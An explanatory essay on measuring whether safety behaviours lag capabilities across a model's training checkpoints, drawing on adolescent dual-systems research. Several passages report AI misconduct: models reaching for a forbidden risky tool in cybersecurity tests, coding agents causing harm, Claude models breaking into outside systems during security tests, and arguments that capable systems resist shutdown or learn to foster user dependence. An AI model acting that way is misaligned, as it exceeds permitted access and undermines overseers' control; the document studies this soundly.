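# Testing whether safety behaviours lag behind capabilities during a model's training

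## What a safety lag is and why adolescents are the comparison

A safety lag is a delay, within one training run, between when a language model develops a capability and when it develops the safety behaviour that should govern its use. Researchers can look for one by running the same tests on each copy of the model that developers save during training. Suppose the copy from 60% of the way through training can write working exploit code, meaning a program that uses a flaw in someone else's software to break in, but does not refuse when a stranger asks it to attack a hospital's server. If the copy from the 95% mark does refuse, then the model had the skill without the safety behaviour for part of the run. The cause of the delay is harder to determine. It might be something general about how models learn, or only the developer's timetable.

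Psychologists have argued for two decades about a similar lag in teenagers, whose ability to reason, or appetite for reward, may mature before their self-control. Their disagreements over measurement are relevant to models too, because it is easy to produce a gap between two growth curves by accident.

*HazardArena* (2026), a test set for models that control robots, contains a small example of the problem. The researchers compared early and final checkpoints from fine-tuning on safe tasks only. Each safe task had an unsafe twin that required much the same movements in a setting where they would do harm. Success rates on both the safe tasks and their unsafe twins rose between the two checkpoints, so the models became more skilled without developing anything resembling refusal. This result fits a general tendency for safety to develop late, but it fits equally well with the absence of any safety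 training.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mid-training comes next and is a shorter stage on selected data such as mathematics and code. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

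*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the training schedule for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mid-training used 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and all of post-training took about 9. Post-training therefore started roughly 84% of the way through the total training time. A copy saved at the 60% mark would date from the middle of pretraining, about two weeks before post-training, the first stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse anything. With a schedule like this, the timing of the stages alone could produce a safety lag.

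The order of stages within post-training also varies, so "late in post-training" refers to different kinds of training in different models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which followed several open models stage by stage, reports that OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, whereas the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put RL before DPO and added a final alignment stage. One branch of OLMo 3 7B skips SFT and goes straight from the pretrained model to RL.

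A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, at one point in training. If the developer also saves the optimiser's state, the running averages that help set the size of each update, other people can resume the run from that point. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training OLMo 2 1B from step 1,907,359, the end of its first training stage, using the original sequence of data with some passages replaced. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in RL, whereas most open releases provide only a handful of checkpoints from the ends of stages.

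### Refusal, honesty and restraint

Three safety behaviours are narrow enough to test, whereas safety as a whole is too broad to time. A model could acquire the three at quite different points in training.

Refusal means declining harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model that declines every request does not qualify. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of account recovery. Helping someone regain access to their own account takes much the same knowledge of authentication as helping someone get into another person's. A model with refusal in this sense helps the owner and declines to help the intruder.

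A model is honest when its answers match what it holds to be true, even if that is incorrect. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives that date is honest but wrong. If it instead agrees with a user who insists on another date, it is dishonest, even if the user is right. Testing for honesty requires evidence of what the model holds to be true besides its own statements. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged this in September 2026, when it expressed regret for making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

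Restraint means using only permitted methods, even when a forbidden action would help finish a task. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a normal tool that always fails and a risky tool that would get the job done. A restrained model tries the normal tool, reports that it does not work, and leaves the risky one alone. In most of the test conditions, the models called the normal tool in more than 89% of episodes, so they were clearly able to act as authorised. In three cybersecurity conditions, they called it in only 20.6% to 51.0% of episodes, because they often went straight to the risky tool.

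It is easy to mistake a model's incompetence for restraint. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents working in project folders, counts incompetence and restraint separately. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than its successor V3.2 (72.4% against 79.6%), but it also failed to find any workable path more often (26.1% against 13.8%). Better execution gave the newer model more chances to do damage. The same problem arises with the early checkpoints in any series, where a model may leave the forbidden action alone only because it cannot carry it out.

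### The two adolescent claims

Writers often merge two versions of the claim about adolescents. The review article *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* introduces both under one heading, as though the first explained the second.

The maturity gap is the claim that adolescents reach adult reasoning ability years before adult self-control. The review gives the usual figures, in which logical reasoning and memory mature by about 16, but self-control and concern for the future mature only in the twenties. On this view, a sixteen-year-old may weigh a medical decision about as well as an adult when there is time and quiet, but still act rashly among friends.

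The dual systems model instead compares sensitivity to reward with impulse control. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), who support the model, describe it in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*. Sensitivity to reward follows an inverted U that peaks in mid-adolescence. Impulse control rises gradually and almost linearly, and performance on tests of planning and of holding back a response peaks later. They tie reward-seeking mainly to the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and control to a network that includes the lateral prefrontal cortex, one of the last regions to mature. In this model, risk-taking rises in mid-adolescence because the pull of reward is strong while control is still growing, and reasoning ability is not part of the explanation.

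So one claim could hold without the other. If self-control were complete at 15, there would be no maturity gap, yet fifteen-year-olds might still take more risks than adults because rewards attracted them more strongly. The driven dual systems model, a relative of the theory, describes nearly this case. In it, control levels off in mid-adolescence and an overactive reward system accounts for the remaining risk-taking. *Mind the gap*, a review of the statistics behind these models, describes their common feature as an imbalance between control and a socioemotional system.

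The theory remains in dispute. Critics objected, among other things, that few studies connected the brain measurements to behaviour outside the laboratory. Strang and her co-authors granted the point but replied that "untested is not the same as inaccurate". Later, *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* looked for the predicted pattern within individuals as they grew up. It found three trajectories, of which two matched parts of the pattern and none matched all of it.

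The question about AI models is mostly a maturity-gap question, which asks whether an ability or the behaviour that should govern it develops first, assuming both eventually reach a high level. Applying the dual systems model would require something in the AI model that corresponds to appetite. The nearest candidate is the tendency to press on with a task whatever stands in the way, which RL could strengthen wherever the score depends on finishing. This matters particularly for restraint, because that tendency could grow while the model's grasp of the rules stayed the same. Tests would then show more rule-breaking at later checkpoints, even though nothing had developed late.

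The comparison with adolescents is limited because developers decide when a model first sees examples of refusal and can change that timing, whereas nobody decides that a child will have logic at 16 and patience at 25. Zhao and colleagues put safety material into mid-training, before any supervised fine-tuning, and the share of malicious requests that got a harmful answer from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. They also point out that safety learned at one stage can fade if later training leaves it out, so a model's safety may decline after improving, which the adolescent theories do not expect of self-control. A lag found in one model therefore can't be generalised beyond that model and its curriculum until someone varies the curriculum.

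Checkpoints also allow tests that psychologists cannot run on teenagers. A teenager who takes the same test twice is older the second time and may remember the questions. A researcher can copy a checkpoint and give it a thousand variants of one question, starting each time from an identical model with no trace of the last attempt. With enough computing power, the researcher can also return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the data in a different order. However, a training run is a single case, while the adolescent studies include many participants.

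### Two expectations about models

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Well before most of these checkpoints existed, they were debating a related question, whether a system's capabilities or its alignment carries over further into unfamiliar situations.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities leap into new domains and its alignment fails to follow. Many different training tasks, he reasons, push a system towards the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. He calls this pull an attractor well, and he sees no comparable pull towards the aims the developers intended. A system that has become good at reaching goals also has its own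 reasons to resist shutdown, which work against whatever its developers trained in earlier. His main analogy is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) is the best-known reply, and it argues that the analogy fails because evolution and AI training work differently. By Pope's deliberately low estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, and for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Culture let people keep some of it, and progress then ran perhaps 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training has no comparable store of lost learning to recover. Pope adds that each person today learns afresh in the modern world, unlike an old model placed in a new setting,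 so a change in human behaviour since the Stone Age is little evidence of how one trained system will behave somewhere new. This seriously weakens the analogy but does less damage to the attractor well, which Soares could defend without mentioning evolution.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argued the opposite, mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, which score a system's output during RL, work even though they are often small additions to a much larger network. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but there is no similar shortcut for achieving an outcome. Language models also pick up human values from ordinary text because people write about values constantly. Millidge's developmental argument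 counts against a safety lag, since young children know what they want, and when they are not getting it, long before they can do much about it. He cautions that a system that optimises hard against its own reward model may find inputs that fool it, and he does not claim to understand fully how values take hold in systems that act partly on trained habit.

The strongest reply accepts most of this but raises a doubt about motivation. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), grants that preferences can run ahead of ability, since he firmly opposes making a super-plague but has no idea how to make one. But he doubts that a system's wish to be obedient or helpful would survive once the system learned on its own, because each discovery would give it options that nobody had in mind during training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the AI company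 Goodfire, gives a reason for this doubt. If a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2, its code will eventually fail or its bridge design will not hold, and it will find the error. But if training meant to instil kindness has also instilled a liking for making users dependent, that flaw will not cause any wrong calculations, and the model can judge it only by its present values.

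Neither side was talking about the order of events inside a training run, and a checkpoint study will not settle their dispute. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would barely change his mind, so finding no lag in today's models would not change it much either. The study is more relevant to Millidge's argument, because most of his evidence concerns judgement, and a model may judge an act harmful and commit it anyway. Checkpoints can show whether a model begins to refrain from harmful acts when it learns to judge them harmful, or only later.

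### Unfinished models at work

In the September 2026 statement, Anthropic called it critical that "alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance". The company was explaining how Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and the sentence is about the whole field's progress from one generation of models to the next. The concern also applies within a single training run. One of the four models involved was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers already run unfinished models with tools for hours at a time, and in security tests they usually leave off the safeguards that protect the released product. If training runs do contain a safety lag, the checkpoints within it are the worst ones to run this way, and a developer would want to identify them before connecting one to anything.

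## Stating the claim in a form that evidence could refute

To identify those checkpoints, a developer needs a claim precise enough for evidence to refute. "Safety lags behind capability" can mean at least five things, and almost any pair of training curves will fit one of them. Psychologists had the same problem with the dual systems model, and their debate is a useful guide to what a checkpoint study should specify in advance.

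### The complaint about dual systems models

In *Arrested development?*, Pfeifer and Allen (2012) argued that recent findings did not fit the dual systems account of adolescence, though they granted that it was intuitive and that many fields had adopted it. In *The audacity of specificity* (2016), they added that researchers were still mostly gathering evidence that agreed with the model, and that words like "imbalance" and "mismatch" made evidence against it hard to find. If the theory is that two brain systems are out of balance in adolescence, it is false only if they are exactly in balance, or if the imbalance is the same at every age. Two measured quantities are almost never exactly equal, so a prediction that they differ will nearly always succeed, whether or not the theory is right.

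Supporters could also explain away results that went against the model. In *The Dual Systems Model*, Shulman, Smith and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence on how the striatum responds to reward. Pfeifer and Allen counted nine studies in that review that found a stronger response in adolescents than in children or adults, four that found the opposite and four that found no age difference. Shulman and colleagues explained the disagreement by separating the anticipation of a reward from its receipt. That may be correct, but they drew the distinction after seeing the results. Pfeifer and Allen suggested measuring anticipation and receipt in the same people, which could refute the refined prediction.

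Predictions about the prefrontal cortex were similarly flexible. Strang and colleagues held that immaturity can appear as too little activity there if a task measures how readily someone engages control, or as too much if it measures how efficiently they achieve it. This is coherent only if researchers classify the task before the scan, and Strang and colleagues conceded that classifying it is not simple. The model also has several versions. In the maturational imbalance model of B. J. Casey's group, unlike in Steinberg's, sensitivity to reward stays high after adolescence. If the driven version is included too, most plausible curves will fit one model or another.

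Shulman and colleagues called the criticism that the model lacked nuance "almost certainly correct". They defended the model as a heuristic that explained teenage risk-taking better than the older view that teenagers reason badly, and they noted that the contrary findings did not support any single alternative. They also made claims that evidence could refute, namely that development follows the two growth curves and that together these produce the extra risk-taking. They said nobody had yet run a comprehensive test of the second claim.

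This defence is reasonable for a research programme but weaker when people act on the model, and Shulman and colleagues themselves pointed to the model's influence on law and public health. A heuristic is not enough for a developer deciding which checkpoints may use real tools.

*On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* responded to the call for predictions that could fail. It used data on 7,558 Americans aged 12 to 25, from a survey with interviews every two years. The researchers derived one pattern from each of two models, and in both, sensation seeking (the appetite for new and intense experiences) exceeds impulse control at ages 14 to 17. Impulse control then overtakes sensation seeking in the dual systems model, but only draws level in the maturational imbalance model. Neither pattern fitted any of the three trajectories in the data. In one trajectory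 group, 31.2% of the sample, sensation seeking was higher than impulse control at every age, which looks more like a lasting trait than a phase. As both models predicted, this group had the highest levels of tobacco, cannabis and alcohol use. Each questionnaire had only three items, so the comparison of levels is rough, but the study could at least show which part of the theory held and which did not. Such tests have remained rare. A later review of research on puberty, *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, describes evidence for the imbalance models as "hard to come by".

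### Five claims about safety and capability

The table separates the claims people might make about one training run. Only late arrival is a safety lag in the strict sense of a delay.

| Claim | Precise form | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | At a named checkpoint, capability meets its standard and safety does not | Safety meets its standard there too, or capability does not |
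| Late arrival | Safety reaches its criterion after capability does, by more than a stated margin | Safety arrives first, or within the margin |
| Slower growth | Between two named checkpoints, safety gains fewer points than capability | Safety gains at least as many points |
| Temporary dip | Safety falls while capability rises, and later recovers | No fall beyond the noise in the test, or no recovery |
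| Permanent shortfall | Safety never reaches its criterion, however long the same kind of training continues | Safety reaches its criterion and stays there |

A safety behaviour can improve more slowly than a capability without arriving later. Suppose a model's refusal rate climbs from 80% to 90% while its success rate at writing exploits climbs from 5% to 60%. Refusal improved more slowly, but the model was refusing most harmful requests before it could do much damage. Conversely, refusal that appears within a few days of post-training has grown very fast but may still have arrived after the capability to do harm.

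The claim about level is the easiest to test but the least informative about development, because a low score at one checkpoint doesn't show whether the behaviour will appear later. Testing for a dip requires checkpoints both before and after it. Pfeifer and Allen cite a meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues in which adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. A researcher who compared only adolescents with adults might have reported a peak in adolescence. A researcher who compares only the middle of a training run with its end could likewise report a dip when the score was just as low earlier.

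The claim that safety permanently falls short of its criterion is easy to refute, but no finite training run can prove it. If safety has not met the criterion by the last checkpoint, it might still do so with more training. For the same reason, supporters of the claim that safety develops late can always say that it needs more time. They should therefore set a deadline, such as the end of the run, after which they will call the result a shortfall.

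A claim that a safety behaviour arrives late also needs to specify a minimum lag. Exact ties are rare, so either the behaviour or the capability will almost always arrive later, even if nothing systematic separates them. Suppose that refusal, honesty and restraint each have an independent 50% chance of arriving after the capability. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. "Some safety behaviour lagged" is therefore a very weak claim, and a study should name the behaviour in advance.

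Pfeifer and Allen found a similar looseness in a brain-imaging study by Mills and colleagues (2014), which they otherwise admired. Of 33 people, 26 showed earlier maturation in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, than in the prefrontal cortex. Only 17 showed earlier maturation in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region at the centre of the theory. The abstract reported that a majority showed earlier maturation in the "amygdala and/or nucleus accumbens", which was true but left out the nearly even split for the reward region.

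### Two ways to calculate the lag

Let *t*C be the point in training at which the capability first reaches its criterion and then keeps it, and let *t*S be the same point for the safety behaviour. The condition about keeping it matters. If refusal passes its criterion at 50% of training, slips below it at 60% and returns for good at 70%, then *t*S is 70%. The lag in training time is

*L* = *t*S − *t*C

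A positive *L* means that the safety behaviour arrived later than the capability. Suppose a model meets the criterion for writing exploit code at 40% of training and the criterion for refusing to write it at 85%. Then *L* is 85 − 40 = +45 percentage points. For that 45% of training, the model could write exploit code but did not reliably refuse to.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how exact these times are. If the developer saved one every 5 points, the capability reached its criterion somewhere between 35% and 40%, and refusal somewhere between 80% and 85%, so the true lag is between 40 and 50 points. The size of the lag also depends on the unit, because "percentage of training" can refer to hours, updates or tokens. On the Olmo 3 schedule, mid-training used less than 2% of the tokens, so a lag lasting that whole stage would look negligible on a graph plotted by tokens.

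The raw lag leaves open whether refusal was hard to learn or whether the developer simply taught it late. To separate the two, let *s*C and *s*S be the points at which relevant training began for the capability and for the safety behaviour. The exposure-adjusted lag compares how long each took from its own start:

*A* = (*t*S − *s*S) − (*t*C − *s*C)

Suppose the model saw relevant code from the beginning, so *s*C is 0%, and first received refusal training at 80%. The capability took 40 points of training to reach its criterion and refusal took 5, so *A* = 5 − 40 = −35. Equivalently, *A* = *L* − (*s*S − *s*C), which subtracts the difference in start times from the raw lag. Refusal training started 80 points later, but refusal took 35 fewer points to reach its criterion, so the raw lag *L* is 45 points.

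Someone deciding whether to connect the 60% checkpoint to the internet should use *L*, because explaining the lag does not make the model at that point any safer. The adjusted figure is useful for investigating why the lag exists and whether a different timetable might remove it.

Psychologists make a comparable adjustment for opportunity. Binge drinking is most common in the early twenties, later than the mid-adolescent peak in the dual systems model. Shulman and colleagues answer that the model concerns the propensity to take risks, and that people in their early twenties have more money, less supervision and legal access to alcohol. They predict that fifteen-year-olds with the same access would drink, crash and gamble more than people in their early twenties, but no one will run that experiment. Laboratory tasks do give every age group the same opportunity, but Shulman and colleagues acknowledge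 that the results are inconsistent. The adjustment may well be right, but while it remains so hard to test, it mainly protects the theory from refutation. In a checkpoint study, researchers should fix *s*S before they see the scores, and developers can also move it deliberately and train again.

#### When did safety training begin?

Determining *s*S is harder than the example suggests. Pretraining text is full of people declining to help with things they think are wrong, in novels, advice columns and arguments on forums. Web pages collected since 2022 also contain copied conversations in which chatbots refuse requests. If all of this counts as relevant exposure, *s*S is 0% and the adjusted lag is (85 − 0) − (40 − 0) = +45, the same as the raw lag. Refusal would then appear to be learned slowly. The adjusted lag changes sign when *s*S is 45%, so the conclusion depends on whether relevant exposure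 began before or after that point.

An early start date treats a character's refusal in a novel as though it were training for an assistant, while a late one ignores the possibility that refusal rose so fast after 80% because the model had already mostly learned it in pretraining. It is best to report the adjusted lag for both dates and to draw a conclusion about learning speed only if the sign is the same for both. The signs differ in this example, so it is safe to conclude only that after direct training in refusal began, refusal reached its criterion within the next 5% of the run.

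The formula also measures elapsed time without accounting for the amount of relevant material. Post-training might devote one example in ten to refusal, while pretraining devotes one document in many thousands to exploits. Five points of post-training could then contain more relevant examples than forty points of pretraining. Where the training data are open, researchers can replace the dates with running counts of relevant examples or tokens, although they must still decide what is relevant. The same doubt applies to *s*C, since a developer may save the most useful code for mid-training.

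Pfeifer and Allen point out a related problem in adolescent research. Age is an imperfect measure of maturity, particularly around puberty, when people of the same age can differ greatly in physical development. In the most thorough comparison that Shulman and colleagues found, self-regulation was related to age but not to pubertal status, whereas sensation seeking was more closely tied to puberty. If one system develops with age and the other with puberty, a graph plotted against age cannot fully show their relative timing. Plotting capabilities and safety behaviours against the percentage of a training run completed has the same limitation.

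### Choosing the end point

Both formulas depend on the criterion, and the final checkpoint may not be the model's mature state, because the model may still be changing when training stops. The popular belief that the brain matures at 25 illustrates the problem. It owes much to a project at the US National Institute of Mental Health in which Jay Giedd and his colleagues scanned children's brains repeatedly as they grew up. Giedd told *Time* in 2004 that the team had expected to follow the children until about 18 or 20, and that if they had to pick a number now, it would probably be 25. The brains were still changing at the ages where the team had planned to stop, and 25 was a guess about what happened after that.

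People then began using the number in sentencing policy and road-safety debates. Steinberg, whose research US courts have cited, said in 2022 that he did not know why people had picked it. Other measures give different ages. In one study that Shulman and colleagues describe, self-reported impulsivity fell steadily from age 15 to 21, with no further age differences up to 25. More recent work on how brain networks are organised across the whole lifespan put the end of a comparable phase at around 32.

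A training run ends for reasons that have little to do with maturity, such as a spent budget or a release date. If the developer resumes training a month later, the old final checkpoint becomes an intermediate one. Researchers have three main ways to set a criterion for maturity, and the choice can reverse the result.

A fixed standard is a score chosen in advance, for example refusing 95% of harmful requests while answering 95% of harmless ones. It means the same thing in every run and does not change if training continues. But the model may never reach it. If the model meets the capability standard 40% of the way through training and has not met the refusal standard by the end, *L* is undefined, and we can say only that any lag exceeds 60 percentage points. The two standards can also differ in difficulty. A demanding standard for refusal and an easy one for exploits will produce a lag by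 themselves, which is part of the wider problem of putting capability and safety on one scale.

Researchers can instead use a share of the final level, such as nine-tenths of the score at the last checkpoint. Any behaviour that ends above zero will then normally have a date, which makes graphs easier to draw but hides a permanent shortfall. A model that ends training by refusing only 20% of harmful requests counts as mature once it refuses 18%. The date also depends on where the run stopped. Suppose exploit-writing passes a useful level at 40% of training but keeps improving, so it reaches nine-tenths of its final score only at 92%, while refusal reaches nine-tenths of its own at 84%. By this measure, safety led by 8 percentage points of training, even though the model could write working exploits for more than half of the run.

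The third choice is a reference model. Researchers run the same tests on an established model and find when each checkpoint series first matches it. This is like comparing teenagers with adults, and it has the same weakness, because researchers must choose whom to use as the standard. Shulman and colleagues note that studies often start adulthood at 18 or 21, the usual ages of legal majority, although they themselves call people aged 18 to 21 late adolescents. A reference model may be excellent at code but mediocre at refusal. Its scores then set a high bar for capability and a low one for safety, which can hide a lag.

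For decisions about risk, a fixed standard is the best of the three, provided it is based on the model's intended use. The capability mark might be the level at which the model could do real damage, and the safety mark might be the level the developer would require before giving the model the tools to do that damage. The other two methods are useful checks, because if *L* is positive under all three, the choice of end point probably did not create the lag.

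### What to write down before testing

Pfeifer and Allen offer a checklist for adolescent research, from the prediction at one end to real-world significance at the other, and advise using it before a study starts and again during analysis and writing. For a checkpoint study of the kind in the example, the entries could be as short as these:

- **Claim:** refusal of requests for exploit code arrives later than the ability to write it, by more than 10 points of training.
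- **Clock:** percentage of total training tokens, with updates as a check.
- **Criteria:** the exact score required on each test, the reason for choosing it, and how long the model must keep it.
- **Start of exposure:** the dates for both behaviours, with an early and a late date for refusal.
- **Deadline:** if refusal has not reached its criterion by the last checkpoint, the result is a shortfall of unknown duration.
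- **Refutation:** the claim fails if refusal arrives first or no more than 10 points later. If the checkpoints are too far apart to tell, the result is undecided.
- **Later explanations:** any distinction introduced after the scores are known, such as one between types of harmful request, needs a new run to test it.

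## Choosing the capability and safety tests

Each criterion in such a plan is a score on a particular test, so the choice of tests can create a lag. In 2009, psychologists argued about the choice of tests in a study that writers still cite as evidence of the maturity gap.

### The 2009 dispute

The American Psychological Association took two positions before the US Supreme Court that seemed to conflict. It argued in a 1990 abortion case that adolescents could make the decision about as well as adults, and in a 2005 death penalty case that people under 18 were too immature to bear full blame for their crimes. Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues defended both positions in 2009, arguing that the two cases involved abilities that mature at different ages.

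The researchers had tested 935 people aged 10 to 30. The cognitive tests covered memory and verbal fluency, and the psychosocial measures included impulsivity, resistance to peers and thinking about the future. Cognitive scores reached adult levels by about age 16, while psychosocial scores kept improving for years afterwards. The researchers argued that a decision about abortion depends mainly on reasoning, because it usually leaves time for thought and advice. Self-control matters more in crimes, which often happen quickly and among friends.

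Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, replied that the tests had captured only a segment of each ability's development. If a memory test is easy for anyone over 16, all the older participants score near the maximum and memory seems to have stopped growing, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that younger participants' real progress barely shows in their scores. Fischer and colleagues thought it "a simple matter" to choose tests that would reverse the result, so that reasoning appeared to develop well into adulthood and psychosocial growth appeared to end at 16. For instance, one could test reasoning by asking people to weigh conflicting medical trials, and self-control by asking them to wait ten minutes for a small prize. Fischer and colleagues also complained that the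 measures were too remote from how adolescents live.

Steinberg and colleagues replied that the critics' view, that development varies with the person and the setting, offered courts no practical alternative to age limits. They also said that their tests, unlike the proposed alternatives, matched the capacities at issue in the two cases.

This is a good answer to the legal question. A court needs to know only whether a sixteen-year-old can understand the choice in front of her, even if her reasoning will keep improving for another decade. But the answer does not support the broader claim that reasoning matures before self-control, because the age at which either one "matures" still depends on how hard the test is. Similarly, a developer can use tests set at the level of real danger to judge whether the 60% checkpoint is safe to connect to the internet, but not to show that, in general, safety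 develops more slowly than capability.

### Calm tests and heated tests

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) later repeated the comparison outside the United States in a much larger study, *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*. They studied people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including Sweden and Kenya. The abstract lists 5,227 participants, but the country totals in the sample description add up to 5,404. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around age 16, and psychosocial maturity only after 18.

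Cognitive scores followed a similar pattern in every country except Jordan, climbing steeply until about 16 and then levelling off, although they rose a little again towards the end of the age range in China, Colombia, India and Thailand. Psychosocial maturity varied much more between countries. In seven countries it rose in a straight line and was still rising at 30, so the data cannot show when it is complete there. It levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya.

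The study extends the finding to more countries, but it does little to answer Fischer's objection because it reused some of the 2009 tasks. Two of its three cognitive measures had a maximum score of 8, which limited how much the best performers could improve. The third, the number of words a person could produce in a minute, had no maximum score.

Icenogle and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "cold" cognition, which is deliberate and unhurried, from "hot" cognition, which happens under emotion, time pressure or the influence of other people. They propose two legal age boundaries, perhaps 16 for calm decisions and 18 or older for heated ones. The proposal is reasonable as policy, but the distinction complicates the comparison, because the two sets of tests differed in the temptation they involved as well as the ability they measured. The cognitive tests were calm exercises such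 as repeating digits backwards, while the psychosocial measures included a gambling task, choices between immediate and delayed rewards, and questions about giving in to friends. To separate the effect of ability from that of temptation, researchers would also need to test reasoning under pressure.

Safety tests often put more pressure on a model than capability tests do. A typical capability test gives the model a clear question and working tools, while a typical safety test adds a manipulative user or an obstacle that only a forbidden action will remove. If pressure makes a model worse at everything, its safety scores will trail its capability scores even when safety and capability are developing together. A study can check for this by running both kinds of test with and without pressure. If the lag appears only when capability tests without pressure are compared with safety tests under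 pressure, pressure is the likelier explanation.

### How a single ability can produce a lag

Loren and Jean Chapman described the general problem in a 1973 book on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for the tasks on which patients did worst, hoping to find the specific fault behind the illness. The Chapmans called a larger deficit on one task than on another a differential deficit. In a short retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman (1984) recalled being puzzled by the field's many contradictory findings. They began to suspect that some of those findings, including their own, resulted from the patients' general difficulty combined with differences between the tests.

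A group that is weaker overall will fall furthest behind on the test that best separates strong performers from weak ones. Such tests are reliable, meaning they give consistent results, and their scores are widely spread. Their items also tend to be of medium difficulty, so making a test harder can enlarge or shrink the group's deficit, depending on how hard the test was to begin with.

A standard formula from test theory shows why. Suppose the probability of passing an item is

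*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the pass rate climbs as ability increases. Take two groups with abilities of 0 and 1, and set *a* to 1. On very easy items (*b* = −3) they pass 95% and 98% of the time, and on very hard ones (*b* = 4) they pass 2% and 5%. In both cases the gap is about 3 points. On items of middling difficulty (*b* = 0.5) they pass 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 points. The difference in ability is the same throughout.

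The formula can also produce a lag when both tests measure the same ability, if one test is harder than the other. Suppose a model has only one ability, which grows steadily from −1 at the start of training to 4 at the end. We give it two tests of that ability, label one "capability" and the other "safety", and set the criterion for both at 80%. If the capability items have a difficulty of 0 and the safety items a difficulty of 2, the model meets the capability criterion 48% of the way through training and the safety criterion at 88%, a lag of 40 percentage points.

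Matching the difficulty is not enough to prevent this. If *b* is 0 for both tests but the safety items discriminate half as well (*a* = 0.5), the capability date stays at 48% while the safety date becomes 75%. A noisy safety test, perhaps with ambiguous prompts or an inconsistent grader, can therefore make safety look late.

In their *Psychological Bulletin* paper, Chapman and Chapman recommend using healthy people alone to match the tests before comparing the groups. They recommend matching on reliability, the distribution of scores, and the average and spread of item difficulty. In a checkpoint study, a set of finished models from other training runs would take the place of the healthy group. Matching the tests on the checkpoints under study would be a mistake, because a researcher who keeps swapping items until the two curves agree will remove a real lag along with a false one.

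Researchers can estimate how well a test discriminates by multiplying the variance of its scores by its reliability. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* did this for a verbal and a spatial memory task, to check that anxiety had not affected one more than the other just because that task was the more sensitive test. The results were 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the spatial figure is almost 50% larger, and a small sample can easily fail to detect a real difference. A checkpoint study can run thousands of items, so it can set a stricter standard, such as requiring the two figures to be within 10% of each other.

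### Building both tests from the same material

Capability and safety tests should match in difficulty, format and pressure. The easiest way to get close to this is to build both from the same items and change only what each test is meant to measure.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) is a good example, although it covers two reasoning skills and no safety behaviour. This study of two families of open models used a false-belief test, which checks whether a model tracks what a character wrongly believes. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away, and then he comes back for it. A model that follows David's point of view should expect him to look in the garage. In matching passages, David watches Marta move the wine, so the model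 should expect him to look in the fridge.

There were 192 such passages. The researchers then added four factual questions to each one to test whether the model could follow the situation at all: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it to the second. The resulting 768 items had the same characters, objects and vocabulary as the original test and were scored the same way. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word a higher probability than a single wrong alternative, so guessing would score 50% on either test.

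In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on the factual questions generally improved earlier than accuracy on false beliefs, and it reached a higher level. Because the two tests share so much, a difference in topic or answer format is unlikely to explain this order. Difficulty could still contribute, because the researchers did not match the tests for it. One exception was the question of who had put the object in its first location, which the model could not answer reliably. It tended to name the character who moved the object later. Rivière and colleagues suspected that the wording caused this error, since some questions used "put" and others "moved", but the final checkpoint still made it when they made the wording nearly identical.

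The order appears in only one training run. The Pythia models stayed at chance on the false-belief test at every size. They trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 or 5 trillion for the OLMo 2 models.

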